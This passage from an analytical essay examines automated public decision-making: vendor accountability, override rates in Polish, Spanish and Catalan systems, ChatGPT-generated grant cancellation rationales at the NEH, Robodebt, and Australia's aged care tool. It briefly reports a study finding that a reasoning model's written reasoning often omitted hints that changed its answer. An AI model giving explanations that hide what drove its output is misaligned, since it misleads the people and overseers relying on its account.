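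Other rules also make it harder for claimants to bring a case against the supplier. A benefits statute names an official, and the supplier owes its contractual duties to the agency, so the claimant usually has no contract to enforce. The constitutional right to due process protects people against government. Gilman (2026) points out in *Code and Consequences* that private firms now essentially run some fraud detection programmes, so it is uncertain whether the right applies to those firms. In *AI Systems as State Actors* (Columbia Law Review, 2019), Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz propose that courts treat suppliers as part of the state when their systems make the government's decisions.

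The existing position makes some sense because it gives a claimant one obvious opponent and prevents the agency from escaping responsibility by blaming its contractor. But the company that knows how the program works may be absent from the case, and may claim that the code is a trade secret, meaning information that has commercial value because competitors do not have it. The agency may be unable to explain the program without the company's help. In the Arkansas home-care litigation, according to *The Automated Administrative State*, officials admitted that they did not know how their system worked, and its authors and vendors could not or would not explain it. An agency could avoid much of this problem by insisting, before it signs the contract, on the right to inspect the code and disclose it to claimants.

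### When code is easier to inspect

Defenders of automation can reply that human officials also misread statutes, and that their mistakes are harder to see. It took a large statistical study to reveal how much US immigration judges differed in their asylum decisions. A claims officer's habits aren't written down, and she may not know them herself. If a program is published, anyone with the right skills can enter the man's 400 dollars, see the 100-dollar reduction and look for the line that caused it. Correcting that line removes the error from every future case, while retraining thousands of officers would take months and might not work.

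France's tax authority must calculate each taxpayer's tax from about 3,500 pages of law. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes the program it used for this as fragile and dependent on a custom language from 1990. Researchers worked out how the old language behaved and built a modern replacement. They aim to use it to audit the program and eventually prove mathematically that the program implements the tax rules correctly. Such a proof would still depend on somebody having stated the rules correctly.

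Lawyers can learn to read code, up to a point. *Catala* (2021) presents a programming language designed for legislation. Its developers gave French lawyers a two-hour course and showed them a piece of US tax law coded with a deliberate error. Seven lawyers said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, and two of them spotted the error. The developers found this very encouraging after so little training, but it also shows the risk of relying on lawyers' sign-off, because the other five were ready to vouch for code that was wrong.

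Software can find the places where a legal text has more than one reading. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* applies every reading of Italy's electoral law that a program could follow to the complete data from the 2022 general election. According to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), different readings elected different deputies, and one reproduced the official result. Language models can now translate legislation into code, and researchers have similarly used a solver to find facts for which the models' versions of an EU provision give different results. An agency could take each difference to an official with the power to settle it before the program handles any claims.

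A test of coded rules is only as good as the answers used to check them. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* finds that earlier projects mostly compared their code with the administration's own program, another calculator or the researchers' own answers. If the agency's program counts wages on payday, the man will lose the same 100 dollars under a new program that matches it. Independent records of how courts or tribunals decided similar cases would be a better test, but projects have rarely used them.

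Much of the code also remains closed. *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology* (2024) examines online tools that estimate whether a household qualifies for benefits. Outsiders usually cannot inspect the tools' code, and because the tools issue no official decision, a wrong answer leaves no paper trail. The study tests such tools by submitting many invented households and checking the results. A family sees only its own result and would have little reason to suspect a mistake, so a family wrongly told that it does not qualify may never apply.

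## How a recommendation becomes the decision

Agencies often answer critics of faulty code by saying that an officer checks each result before it takes effect. If the program wrongly takes 100 dollars from the man with the casual job, the officer can give it back. But her chance of noticing the mistake depends on how the office organises her work, which managers can change without altering the statute, the instrument of delegation or the program's rules.

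### The office changes and the law does not

Suppose the welfare department starts at stage 2, where the software recommends and the officer chooses. She handles 20 claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, or about 22 minutes each.

A designer then notices that officers nearly always agree with the program, and saves them a click by filling in the recommended outcome, which moves the department to stage 3. Managers want to know where the program goes wrong, so they require a written explanation from any officer who changes the entry. Next they raise the daily target to 80 claims, which leaves an officer less than six minutes for each. An explanation takes ten minutes to write, long enough to process almost two claims. When a backlog builds up, the department adds a rule that sends out the program's outcome if nobody has opened a file within five working days, which puts those files at stage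 4.

Each change has a sensible purpose, and none needs a vote in parliament. The last change may be unlawful without an authorising provision, but an outsider would be unlikely to notice it. A button that approves 200 refusals at once has much the same effect, and it leaves an officer's name on every file. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, warns in an article on UK benefits that a lack of human oversight may amount to unlawful fettering or delegation. The further step to stage 5 is to remove the override, as Australia did with its aged care assessments.

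Time pressure is hard to relieve because saving time is usually a reason for buying the software. In March 2025 a minister told the UK Parliament that automation at the Department for Work and Pensions had handled 44.46 million claims and saved 3.4 million staff hours. That is an average of about 4.6 minutes per claim. Some of this software presumably does clerical work that needs little checking, but where a decision needs checking, a five-minute review would take longer than the average time saved. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on human oversight in US public benefits, urges agencies to give reviewers dedicated time, training and support for overturning the software's decisions.

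Software can also determine which claims an officer reviews. The British department's Advances Model gives new claims for advance payments of universal credit a fraud risk score and flags those above a threshold for staff to review. An officer can clear a claimant whom the model has wrongly flagged, but nothing prompts her to look at the unflagged claims. Whoever sets the threshold therefore controls part of the outcome, even if the officer examines every flagged claim carefully.

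### Skill and blame

Other pressures build up over years. An officer who spent a decade assessing need from scratch may recognise a bad recommendation quickly, but a successor who has only ever approved recommendations has had less practice.

Some evidence that relying on AI can erode skill comes from medicine. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish clinics introduced it to help doctors spot growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before the change and 22.4 percent afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients may explain part of the fall. Spotting a growth on a screen also differs from judging whether a person is in need, and knowledge of benefits law may fade more slowly.

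An officer also risks more blame for overriding the system than for following it. If she accepts a refusal that turns out to be wrong, she has done what the system and her colleagues would have done. If she overrides one and the claimant turns out to be a fraudster, she is the one who made the exception. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested a similar situation in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), asking about 2,000 US adults to act as mock jurors in cases where a patient had been harmed. When an AI had advised standard treatment, jurors judged doctors more favorably if they followed the advice than if they rejected it. Doctors who rejected advice to give unusual treatment got no similar protection. A cautious doctor who read these results would have a reason unrelated to the patient's care for agreeing with the AI.

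### Explaining a rejection but not an acceptance

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) in immigration enforcement. The tool applies set rules to a wide pool of records and returns cases in order of priority, with recommended actions. A member of staff then accepts or rejects each recommendation.

According to Privacy International, a campaign group that examined documents the Home Office had disclosed, officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group asks what is to stop busy officials from rubber-stamping recommendations when agreeing is so much less work.

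The Home Office's answer appears in a decision by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator for data protection and freedom of information. The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC only makes recommendations, and that the department encourages staff to reject inappropriate ones and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. However, a target for the number of cases closed would favour acceptance just as effectively as a target for acceptances. Privacy International mentions "punishing targets and casework backlogs" in its argument but gives no figures.

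Explanations for rejecting recommendations are worth collecting because they help designers find faulty rules. Requiring an explanation for every acceptance would probably produce thousands of entries reading "agreed". The Home Office could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of acceptances, which would make agreeing take slightly more effort and provide some evidence of what officials had considered. Privacy International took the dispute to the data protection regulator on 18 August 2025 in its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, which covers IPIC and a second tool used for reviewing electronic monitoring.

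Officials do not always follow a recommendation, even when only disagreeing with it requires a reason. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consult a risk assessment before setting bail, and made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. A judge who departed from the default had to give a reason, though a few words were enough. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that judges often did depart from it, and that the law's early effects faded as they returned to their old habits. Judges have high status and considerable independence, which puts them in a stronger position to disagree than an immigration caseworker with a long queue and a line manager.

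### Override rates in three European systems

The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, is the usual measure of whether human review makes a difference. The best-known figures come from Poland and Spain and predate 2025.

In 2014 Poland introduced a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles from their answers to a questionnaire. The profile determined which kinds of help a job centre could offer, and people in the third profile could get very little. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported in 2015 that they had done so in only 0.58 percent of cases, according to national figures from the labour ministry. The foundation linked this to clerks' lack of time, fear of supervisors and belief that the computer was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the scheme's legal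 basis in 2018, and the government abandoned it the following year.

Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man reported for domestic violence will attack the woman again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, the software assigns a risk level, and that level guides how much protection she receives. Eticas, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the software's level in about 95 percent of cases. They could raise the level but not lower it. Spain replaced this version of the system in January 2025.

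Prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate how likely prisoners are to reoffend violently, among other risks. Its scores inform decisions on leave and parole. Staff disagreed with the tool in 3.2 percent of cases, according to figures that the Spanish press reported in 2021.

The three rates do not measure exactly the same thing. Spanish police could only raise a score, so their rate leaves out every officer who thought the score was too high. Staff can also act on a disagreement before the system produces an output. A Polish clerk who wanted to help someone could choose whichever of two defensible questionnaire answers led to the profile she preferred, and the records would show no override.

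### How many errors survive

An override rate limits how many errors reviewers can have corrected. If a program gets 10 percent of 10,000 claims wrong, it makes 1,000 errors. Reviewers who change 0.6 percent of the outcomes change 60. Even if all 60 changes are right, 940 errors, or 94 percent, remain.

If a share *e* of outputs is wrong and reviewers change a smaller share *o*, at least (*e* − *o*)/*e* of the errors remain uncorrected. The table applies this formula to the three systems, using a purely hypothetical error rate of 10 percent.

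| System | Outputs changed | Errors that survive, at minimum, if 10 percent of outputs are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling | 0.58% | 94% |
| RisCanvi | 3.2% | 68% |
| VioGén | about 5% | about 50% |

The real result would usually be worse, because reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose they change the program's decision on 5 percent of 10,000 claims. If 300 of those 500 changes correct an error and 200 introduce one, the number of errors falls from 1,000 to 900, a reduction of only a tenth. If fewer than half of the changes were right, the review would increase the number of errors.

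### Telling an accurate program from an inattentive officer

A low override rate can mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping the program's recommendations or that the program makes few errors. Suppose reviewers in two departments each change 0.6 percent of outcomes. In the first, the program is wrong in 0.6 percent of cases and the officers catch every error. In the second, the program is wrong in 10 percent of cases and the officers catch 6 percent of those errors. The difference may also matter legally. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a score can itself count as the decision if the official "draws strongly" on it, but officials might follow an accurate score after checking it properly.

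A tester can tell the two departments apart by putting 50 wrong recommendations into the officers' normal queue, using invented claimants so that no real person loses a payment. Officers in the first department should catch nearly all of them, while those in the second would catch about three. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

The planted errors have to resemble the program's real ones. Anyone would question a claimant with savings of 5 billion dollars, so an error involving a hospital bill in the fourth attachment is a fairer test. Officers may also take more care if they know that some files are fake, which is good in itself but distorts the measurement.

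Planted errors test the officers but do not measure how often the program is wrong. To estimate that, a department can ask a second officer to decide a random sample of real claims without seeing the recommendation or the first officer's decision. Suppose she decides 500 claims and reaches a different outcome from the program in 60, while the original reviewers had changed its recommendation in only three. Some of the 60 differences may reflect the ordinary disagreement between officials seen in the figures for US asylum judges, so the department can't assume that the reviewers missed 57 errors.

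So a third officer should decide the same 500 claims, also blind. If the two blind officers disagree with each other on 55 claims, the program disagrees with each of them about as often as they disagree with each other. If they disagree on only 10, most of the 60 differences deserve a closer look, and the original reviewers probably missed many errors. At 20 minutes a claim, the two blind reviews take about 333 hours, or roughly nine weeks of one person's time, which is little for a department with hundreds of thousands of claims.

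### Experiments on deference

The common explanation for low override rates is automation bias, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc define as overreliance on algorithmic advice despite warning signals from other sources. They tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, published as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants made a personnel decision about teachers after receiving a prediction about the candidates and other information that contradicted it. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

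In the first experiment, 605 participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. The same was true of the 904 participants in the second, but they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. In the third, 1,345 civil servants also showed no special deference to the algorithm, and the effect of stereotypes did not appear. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent national scandal, in which Dutch authorities had wrongly pursued families over childcare benefits, had made officials more alert to discrimination.

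These results are evidence against the idea that officials find computers uniquely persuasive. They do not show that officials review advice well, because participants could have deferred too much to both sources. The experiment also left out much of office work, including daily targets, supervisors and fields already filled in with "refuse". If those conditions lead officers to agree with software, officers might agree with a colleague's memo for the same reasons, and replacing the software with a person would change little.

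Evidence from a real office is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores, creating an accidental version of the planted-error test. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared the wrong scores with those workers should have seen. Workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even where departing from the score required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the families and evidently used it.

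Language models may be harder to check, because their advice comes with a fluent explanation. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in the use of AI, six cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. Half the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored about 73 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for the others. The trial was small, and a tool that is wrong half the time would not stay in use for long. But doctors are experts with a strong interest in getting the answer right, and their AI training did not fully protect them from the errors.

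Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and compared them with the research on how people use algorithmic advice. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make faulty systems look acceptable. Green proposed instead that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works.

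Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite Green's article to support their claim that human oversight improves outcomes and reduces harm, but the article is far more pessimistic. They acknowledge that existing research doesn't clearly establish which kind of oversight suits benefits or what training reviewers need. Their first recommendation, that agencies consider whether an algorithm is appropriate before deciding how to supervise it, is close to Green's. The Allegheny study suggests that Green's conclusion is too sweeping for workers who have independent information and some discretion to use it, though the conclusion fits the Polish clerks much better.

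### When software drafts the reasons

Written reasons used to be some evidence that an official had thought about a case. An officer had to open a man's hospital bill to write a page explaining why the debt did not put him in need. She might have reasoned badly or dishonestly, but she could hardly have avoided learning about the debt.

A language model can give the date and amount of the bill, cite the statute and explain why the debt makes no difference, all before she opens the file. Specific detail therefore no longer suggests that a person considered the case, and the software's logs become more important as evidence. A court can still test the reasons themselves, as in the Canadian visa cases.

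A full explanation may help the man, because it is easier to challenge than a stock sentence and may reveal that the department has misread his bank statement. But he cannot assume that it describes what produced the result. Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the answer given by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

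Drafting software can also make the burden of justification more uneven. If it writes a page supporting the recommended refusal and nothing supporting a grant, an officer who disagrees has to write her reasons from scratch. A department could have the software draft both letters and hide its recommendation until the officer has chosen one. Overriding the recommendation would then take no more typing than agreeing with it. She might still choose without reading either letter, so the department would still need to test her work with planted errors.

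### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In one US case, people outside the proper chain of authority used a chatbot to supply reasons for ending federal grants. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds research, books and archives. Its statute gives the power to award grants to its chairperson, who must generally hear from an expert council first. In April 2025, more than 1,400 grant holders learned that their funding, worth over 100 million dollars in total, had ended. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body within the Executive Office of the President, had run the process.

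In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) used emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct how staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) chose grants to cancel. President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff rated their grants for a connection to DEI. Justin Fox of DOGE, who had no experience of administering grants, then looked for more to cancel among those the staff had marked "not applicable". He pasted each project's short description into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin its answer with yes or no and stay under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI or consult the grant applications, and he copied the answers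 word for word into a spreadsheet column for the "DEI Rationale".

Some of the answers were poor. ChatGPT answered yes for a project on the plastics industry's influence on city building codes, summarised the project and added the tag "#DEI". It also answered yes for a plan to digitise old books with movable paper flaps, because the plan would promote "inclusivity in digitization efforts". A discussion series about Chinese American veterans got a yes, while one for veterans in West Texas got a no.

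The acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that the rationales came from ChatGPT, but he could see that some were weak. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that a project should continue if its rationale showed no DEI component, but he conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff then sent the termination notices from addresses outside the agency's official email system, with McDonald's typed signature.

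McDonald held the legal authority over the grants and had spotted the kind of error that human review is supposed to catch. But he ended up making recommendations to people who had no statutory power over the grants. More time or better training would not have helped him.

ChatGPT's influence is harder to judge. DOGE's lists marked about 1,477 grants for cancellation, and only about 40 grants awarded under President Biden survived. The court certified a separate group of grant holders who had lost their funding without any DEI label. For many projects, then, a "no" from ChatGPT would not have saved the grant, and the rationales supported a result that DOGE was already pursuing. McMahon would not have been surprised if ChatGPT had inferred what its user wanted and supplied it, though the West Texas answer shows that it did not always do so.

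On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the terminations were unlawful on three grounds. They punished viewpoints and political associations in breach of the First Amendment, they classified projects by race, sex, religion and similar traits, and DOGE had no statutory authority to choose which grants to end. All three grounds would still apply if Fox had written every rationale himself. McMahon also held that AI-generated classifications become the government's own for constitutional purposes once it adopts them in its official actions. An Australian deeming clause has a similar effect, but here a court attributed the classifications to the government, and did so to hold it to account.

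McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices but did not order it to pay the grants immediately. The government appealed on 6 July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, an online record of the case. On 5 August McMahon ordered that 2.5 percent of the grant money be set aside for possible legal fees. The appeal was still pending in late August 2026.

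The grant holders could not have learned about ChatGPT from their letters. One version said their grants no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities" and that the agency was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda. When they sued, the government first produced 27 documents as the complete record of its decision, none of which mentioned generative AI. The prompt and the rationales emerged only after McMahon ordered a fuller search and allowed the plaintiffs' lawyers to question the officials under oath. The search produced about 3,700 more documents. National scholarly associations and a class of more than a thousand grant holders could keep up the lawsuit for a year, but the man with the hospital debt would have to challenge his single refusal alone.

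## Robodebt and the Australian aged care algorithm, step by step

Robodebt, an Australian scheme to find and recover overpaid welfare, ran from 2015 to 2019. The debts it calculated from averaged income had no lawful basis. The Integrated Assessment Tool has set funding levels for older people's care at home since November 2025, under an Act that expressly lets a computer program make the decision. Despite their nearly opposite legal foundations, both programmes moved practical control from front-line staff to the people who designed the calculation.

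### How averaging produces a debt

Australian unemployment and student payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office receives annual figures from employers. Under Robodebt, the Department of Human Services, which ran the Centrelink welfare offices, compared those annual figures with the income people had reported while on benefits. If the tax figure was higher and the person did not explain the difference, software spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights and recalculated the benefit.

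Under the earlier rule, the man's benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above 200 dollars in a fortnight. Suppose he earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the tax year, then lost his job and received 600 dollars a fortnight in benefits for the second half, when he correctly reported earning nothing. His employer gave the whole year as his period of employment, so the software divides 26,000 dollars by the 26 fortnights in the year.

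| Each fortnight on benefits (dollars) | Using actual income | Using averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | 0 | 400 |
| Benefit due | 600 | 200 |
| Benefit he received | 600 | 600 |
| Apparent overpayment | 0 | 400 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to $5,200, and the department could add a 10 percent recovery fee of $520, even though he owes nothing.

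Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, which people who move on and off benefits seldom have. It can also hide a real overpayment. A woman on the same benefit who earned 2,600 dollars in one fortnight and did not report it was entitled to nothing for that fortnight. Averaged over the year, her income is 100 dollars a fortnight, so the software finds no debt.

### The end of the officers' checks

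Before 2015, the Secretary of the Department of Social Services held legal authority over welfare debts, and Human Services staff exercised it as delegates. An officer looked at each income mismatch and could require an employer to hand over payroll records. Officers sometimes averaged income, which was as unlawful then as it was later, but they controlled the decisions in practice and usually looked for better evidence first. They dealt with about 20,000 cases a year.

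Practical control began to move while the scheme was still a budget proposal. In December 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not comply with the legislation. Early versions of the proposal said parliament might need to change the law, but by March 2015 the version for cabinet said no legislation was necessary. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects. The officials who designed the measure had no power to change how the statute counted income, but their design had that effect.

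From July 2015, staff still handled each case, but they no longer had to ask employers for records before relying on an average. Their involvement made little difference to the result because they applied the same bad rule. In September 2016 the department introduced an online system on a large scale, and the number of letters rose to about 20,000 a week. Recipients had to confirm or correct the tax office's figure online. If they did not respond, the system could raise a debt from the average without an officer examining the case. This was stage 4 of the earlier scale, with an override that depended on the recipient noticing the letter and knowing how to answer it.

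The new process also reversed the burden of proof. The law required the department to have evidence that a person owed money, but in practice the person had to prove that they did not, sometimes with payslips more than five years old. The man in the example would have had to find his old employer and show that he had stopped work in December. Some people had moved and never saw the first letter.

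After a public outcry in early 2017, the department changed the letters and offered more help by telephone, but it kept averaging income. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal. The ruling undermined hundreds of thousands of debts, but it helped only the person who had brought the case because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In August 2018 a law firm gave Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and Social Services never asked for a final version.

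### The *Amato* orders and the settlements

Individual challenges could also end before a judge ruled on them. When Madeleine Masterton sued in the Federal Court in February 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero. Deanna Amato sued a few months later, after the department had demanded $2,754 from her and taken about $1,700 from her tax refund. Once it had her payroll records, the department recalculated her debt as $1.48. Her case went ahead, partly over interest on the money the department had taken.

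The government had meanwhile asked the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, for an opinion, and in September 2019 he advised that averaging alone could not support a debt. The department announced on 19 November that it would stop raising debts in that way. Eight days later, with the government's agreement, the court declared that the demand in Amato's case was not valid because the information before the decision-maker could not have satisfied anyone that she owed the money.

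The problem in *Amato* was therefore the evidence for the debt, not the use of a computer. Section 6A had allowed programs to make social security decisions since 2001, but only decisions that the Secretary could make. The Secretary could not lawfully base a debt on an average, so a program acting in the Secretary's name could not do so either.

In May 2020 the government promised to refund 721 million dollars. That November it settled a class action for a further 112 million dollars, including legal costs. Justice Murphy approved the settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* in June 2021. According to his judgment, the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least 1.763 billion dollars against about 433,000 people, and had recovered about 751 million dollars from about 381,000 of them. He called the scheme "a shameful chapter" in the administration of social security. In September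 2025, after group members argued that new evidence showed officials knew the scheme was unlawful, the government agreed to pay another 475 million dollars in compensation, subject to the court's approval.

### The Royal Commission

Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the Royal Commission. Her July 2023 report described Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Commission heard from the families of people who had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices. It also examined the budget. The government had expected the measures to save about 4.7 billion dollars, but they saved about 406 million and cost about 971 million to carry out.

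Two recommendations dealt directly with automation. Recommendation 17.1 was that the government consider a consistent legal framework in which people affected by an automated decision would have a clear path to review. Departments would explain the process in plain language on their websites and let independent experts examine the business rules and algorithms. Recommendation 17.2 was for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical quality, fairness, bias and ease of use. By then the health department was testing its own assessment tool.

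### The 2023 aged care trial

The Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) is a digital questionnaire that an assessor completes while interviewing an older person. An algorithm then uses the answers to assign the person a funding level. *Dot points on override* (2026), a bundle of emails and other papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law, shows how use of the tool changed before launch.

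The department started a three-month trial in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments, mainly as data for designing the funding levels. Human delegates still held legal authority over people's care, and assessors had a large say in the delegates' decisions. The consulting firm Taylor Fry then reviewed the data and found that assessors had used each of three questionnaires, two on incontinence and one on depression, in fewer than 3 percent of assessments, or about 660 at most. This was probably because few people met the criteria for those questions. Assessors had also rarely used the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them.

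Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data could support a system that would "operate alongside funding assessments rather than determine funding directly". It thought it prudent to run such a system for a time with no direct effect on funding. Its review did not cover whether the system would be good enough to remove the human decision-maker. Yet when the department drafted an answer in October 2025 for staff who might ask how it knew the algorithm would get the outcome right, it began with the 22,000 assessments. The department later had a better argument, because more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 had informed changes to the algorithm.

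Assessors at first expected to make the final decision. HelloCare (2025), an Australian aged care news site, describes a May 2025 workforce guide that let them accept or adjust the tool's results and add their own recommendations, and the software had buttons for doing so. Under that guidance, the tool would have been at stage 2 or 3, since the program would have supplied a level that a qualified person could change.

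### Two weeks in October

On 14 October 2025, two and a half weeks before the new system started, a senior official circulated dot points on the override. The dot points described "assessment delegates" deciding people's funding levels from the information in the tool, although they had to follow criteria in the rules.

In an email five days later, an official compared the algorithm with Recommendation 17.1 and wrote that independent experts could examine it because it was "not a black box model". The Aged Care Rules, which are subordinate to the Act, set out the algorithm's first two layers, covering what a person can do and how far existing help meets their needs. The third layer adjusts for combinations of problems that increase a person's needs, using regression equations (formulas fitted to data) that the rules did not contain. The official also warned that some draft instructions "still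 run into the authority issue". The department blacked out most of the surrounding discussion, including material it treated as legally privileged.

On 31 October, the day before launch, the department told assessors about a new edition of their manual. Assessors could still override the tool to recommend certain short-term programmes, or to recommend residential care if they were not also recommending ongoing care at home. They were not allowed to use it to change someone's ongoing home-support level, for example from level 3 to level 4. At launch, level 3 was worth about 22,000 dollars a year and level 4 about 30,000.

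Managers' talking points presented this as clarifying the rules, but a staff question that officials drafted in the same document referred to "removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The department's legal explanation was that section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules prescribed the criteria for each level and did not allow a different level. The department pointed out that assessors still used clinical judgement when they completed the questionnaire.

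The override button remained, but assessors had to enter a reason when they used it. The department planned to monitor overrides as part of managing its contracts with assessment organisations. Those contracts were worth 1.5 billion dollars over five years, according to *Aged care single assessment system*, a page from the Australian National Audit Office. The department promised a "supportive and educational approach", but a contractor would still have good reason to discourage its staff from using the button.

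HelloCare (2026) reports that the department removed the override without public consultation or announcement. The department put the manual on its website, where few families were likely to read it. Lynda Henderson, a consultant in the sector, had been a member of a working group on the tool's design, and called the result a fundamental betrayal of what the group had intended.

### Who decides under the Act

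Australia's *Aged Care Act 2024* started on 1 November 2025. Section 78 requires the System Governor, the Act's name for the head of the department, to set a person's level according to the rules. The rules can specify a method that the System Governor must follow, including how to adjust for combined problems. An assessor gathers and reports the facts, so the Act separates the assessment from the funding decision.

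Section 582 lets the System Governor arrange for programs to make that decision and several others. A deeming clause treats the program's action as the System Governor's. Only a senior executive can make such an arrangement on the System Governor's behalf. Section 583 requires the same kind of reasonable steps as the SMS sender ID law, and failing to take them likewise does not invalidate the program's decisions.

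Senior executives made the arrangements. The November 2025 version of the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administration actions* records that programs decide levels for ongoing home support and ongoing residential care, while assessment delegates decide other levels. Programs also set people's priority and allocate places. The mid-October dot points had listed delegates as deciding home-support levels, but within weeks the statement described those decisions as automated. The health department later added an arrangement that the veterans' department had made for means testing.

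When a woman in her eighties applies for help at home, the System Governor therefore holds the legal authority. The assessor influences the answers, but whoever wrote the rules and equations controls in practice how much those answers count. Her notice must give her level, its start date and how to seek reconsideration. Section 79 does not require reasons, but section 88 requires them for her priority category.

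### What "not correct" covers

Two official statements about overriding the program concern different people and different kinds of mistake, so the Act supports both, although they seem to conflict. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's guide to the Act, *Automating administrative processes*, says the System Governor or a delegate "can always override" an incorrect automated action. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that assessors have no authority under current law to replace the system's decisions, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

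Section 582(4) allows the System Governor to substitute a decision if satisfied that the program's action "is not correct". Section 83 requires the System Governor to change a funding level if satisfied that the assessment was inaccurate or the decision was otherwise incorrect. Suppose the assessor recorded that the woman showers without help, but her daughter washes her every morning. The program placed her at level 3 based on a false answer, and the System Governor must correct the level if the true answer would lead to a different one.

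Now suppose that every answer is accurate and the program has followed the rules, but after two hours in the woman's home the assessor is convinced that she needs level 5. Level 3 is still the correct level in law because the rules define what is correct, so the power to substitute does not apply. Section 582 expressly allows the System Governor to decide the case personally, but the System Governor would have to follow the same rules and would reach level 3 again.

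The Act's wording counts against any argument by the woman's lawyer that a plainly unsuitable level is "not correct" in a broader sense. Australian tribunals usually look for the "correct or preferable" decision, where "preferable" covers cases with more than one lawful answer, but the Act uses only "correct". The older doctrines on delegation do not help her much either. A decision-maker cannot fetter a discretion that the rules do not leave them. The Act also requires delegates to comply with the System Governor's directions, so an assessment delegate who accepts the result on instructions is not acting unlawfully under dictation.

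The tool therefore operates at stage 4 for factual errors and at stage 5 for clinical disagreement. Even factual errors can be difficult to correct. The October talking points gave delegates 42 days from the original decision to request a correction, a limit that does not appear in section 83. The woman has 28 days to seek reconsideration. She may also struggle to find an error in the calculation, because the rules did not include the equations needed to check it.

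### Reviews, a bill and two inquiries

Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that requests for review rose nearly sixfold. The rise is a sign of dissatisfaction, but it cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because some people will challenge a level that correctly follows the rules and others will never challenge a wrong one.

In April 2026 the Ombudsman announced an investigation. The human rights and age discrimination commissioners supported it in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) and called for human oversight and accessible review. By mid-year the government had offered a way to escalate complex cases. SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026) reports that this did not satisfy critics, who wanted assessors to regain the power to override the algorithm.

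The opposition Coalition wrote that demand into a bill, the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026. It passed the Senate, where the government lacks a majority. Labor, the governing party, then moved to shut down debate, and the bill stalled, according to the trade publication Aged Care Insite.

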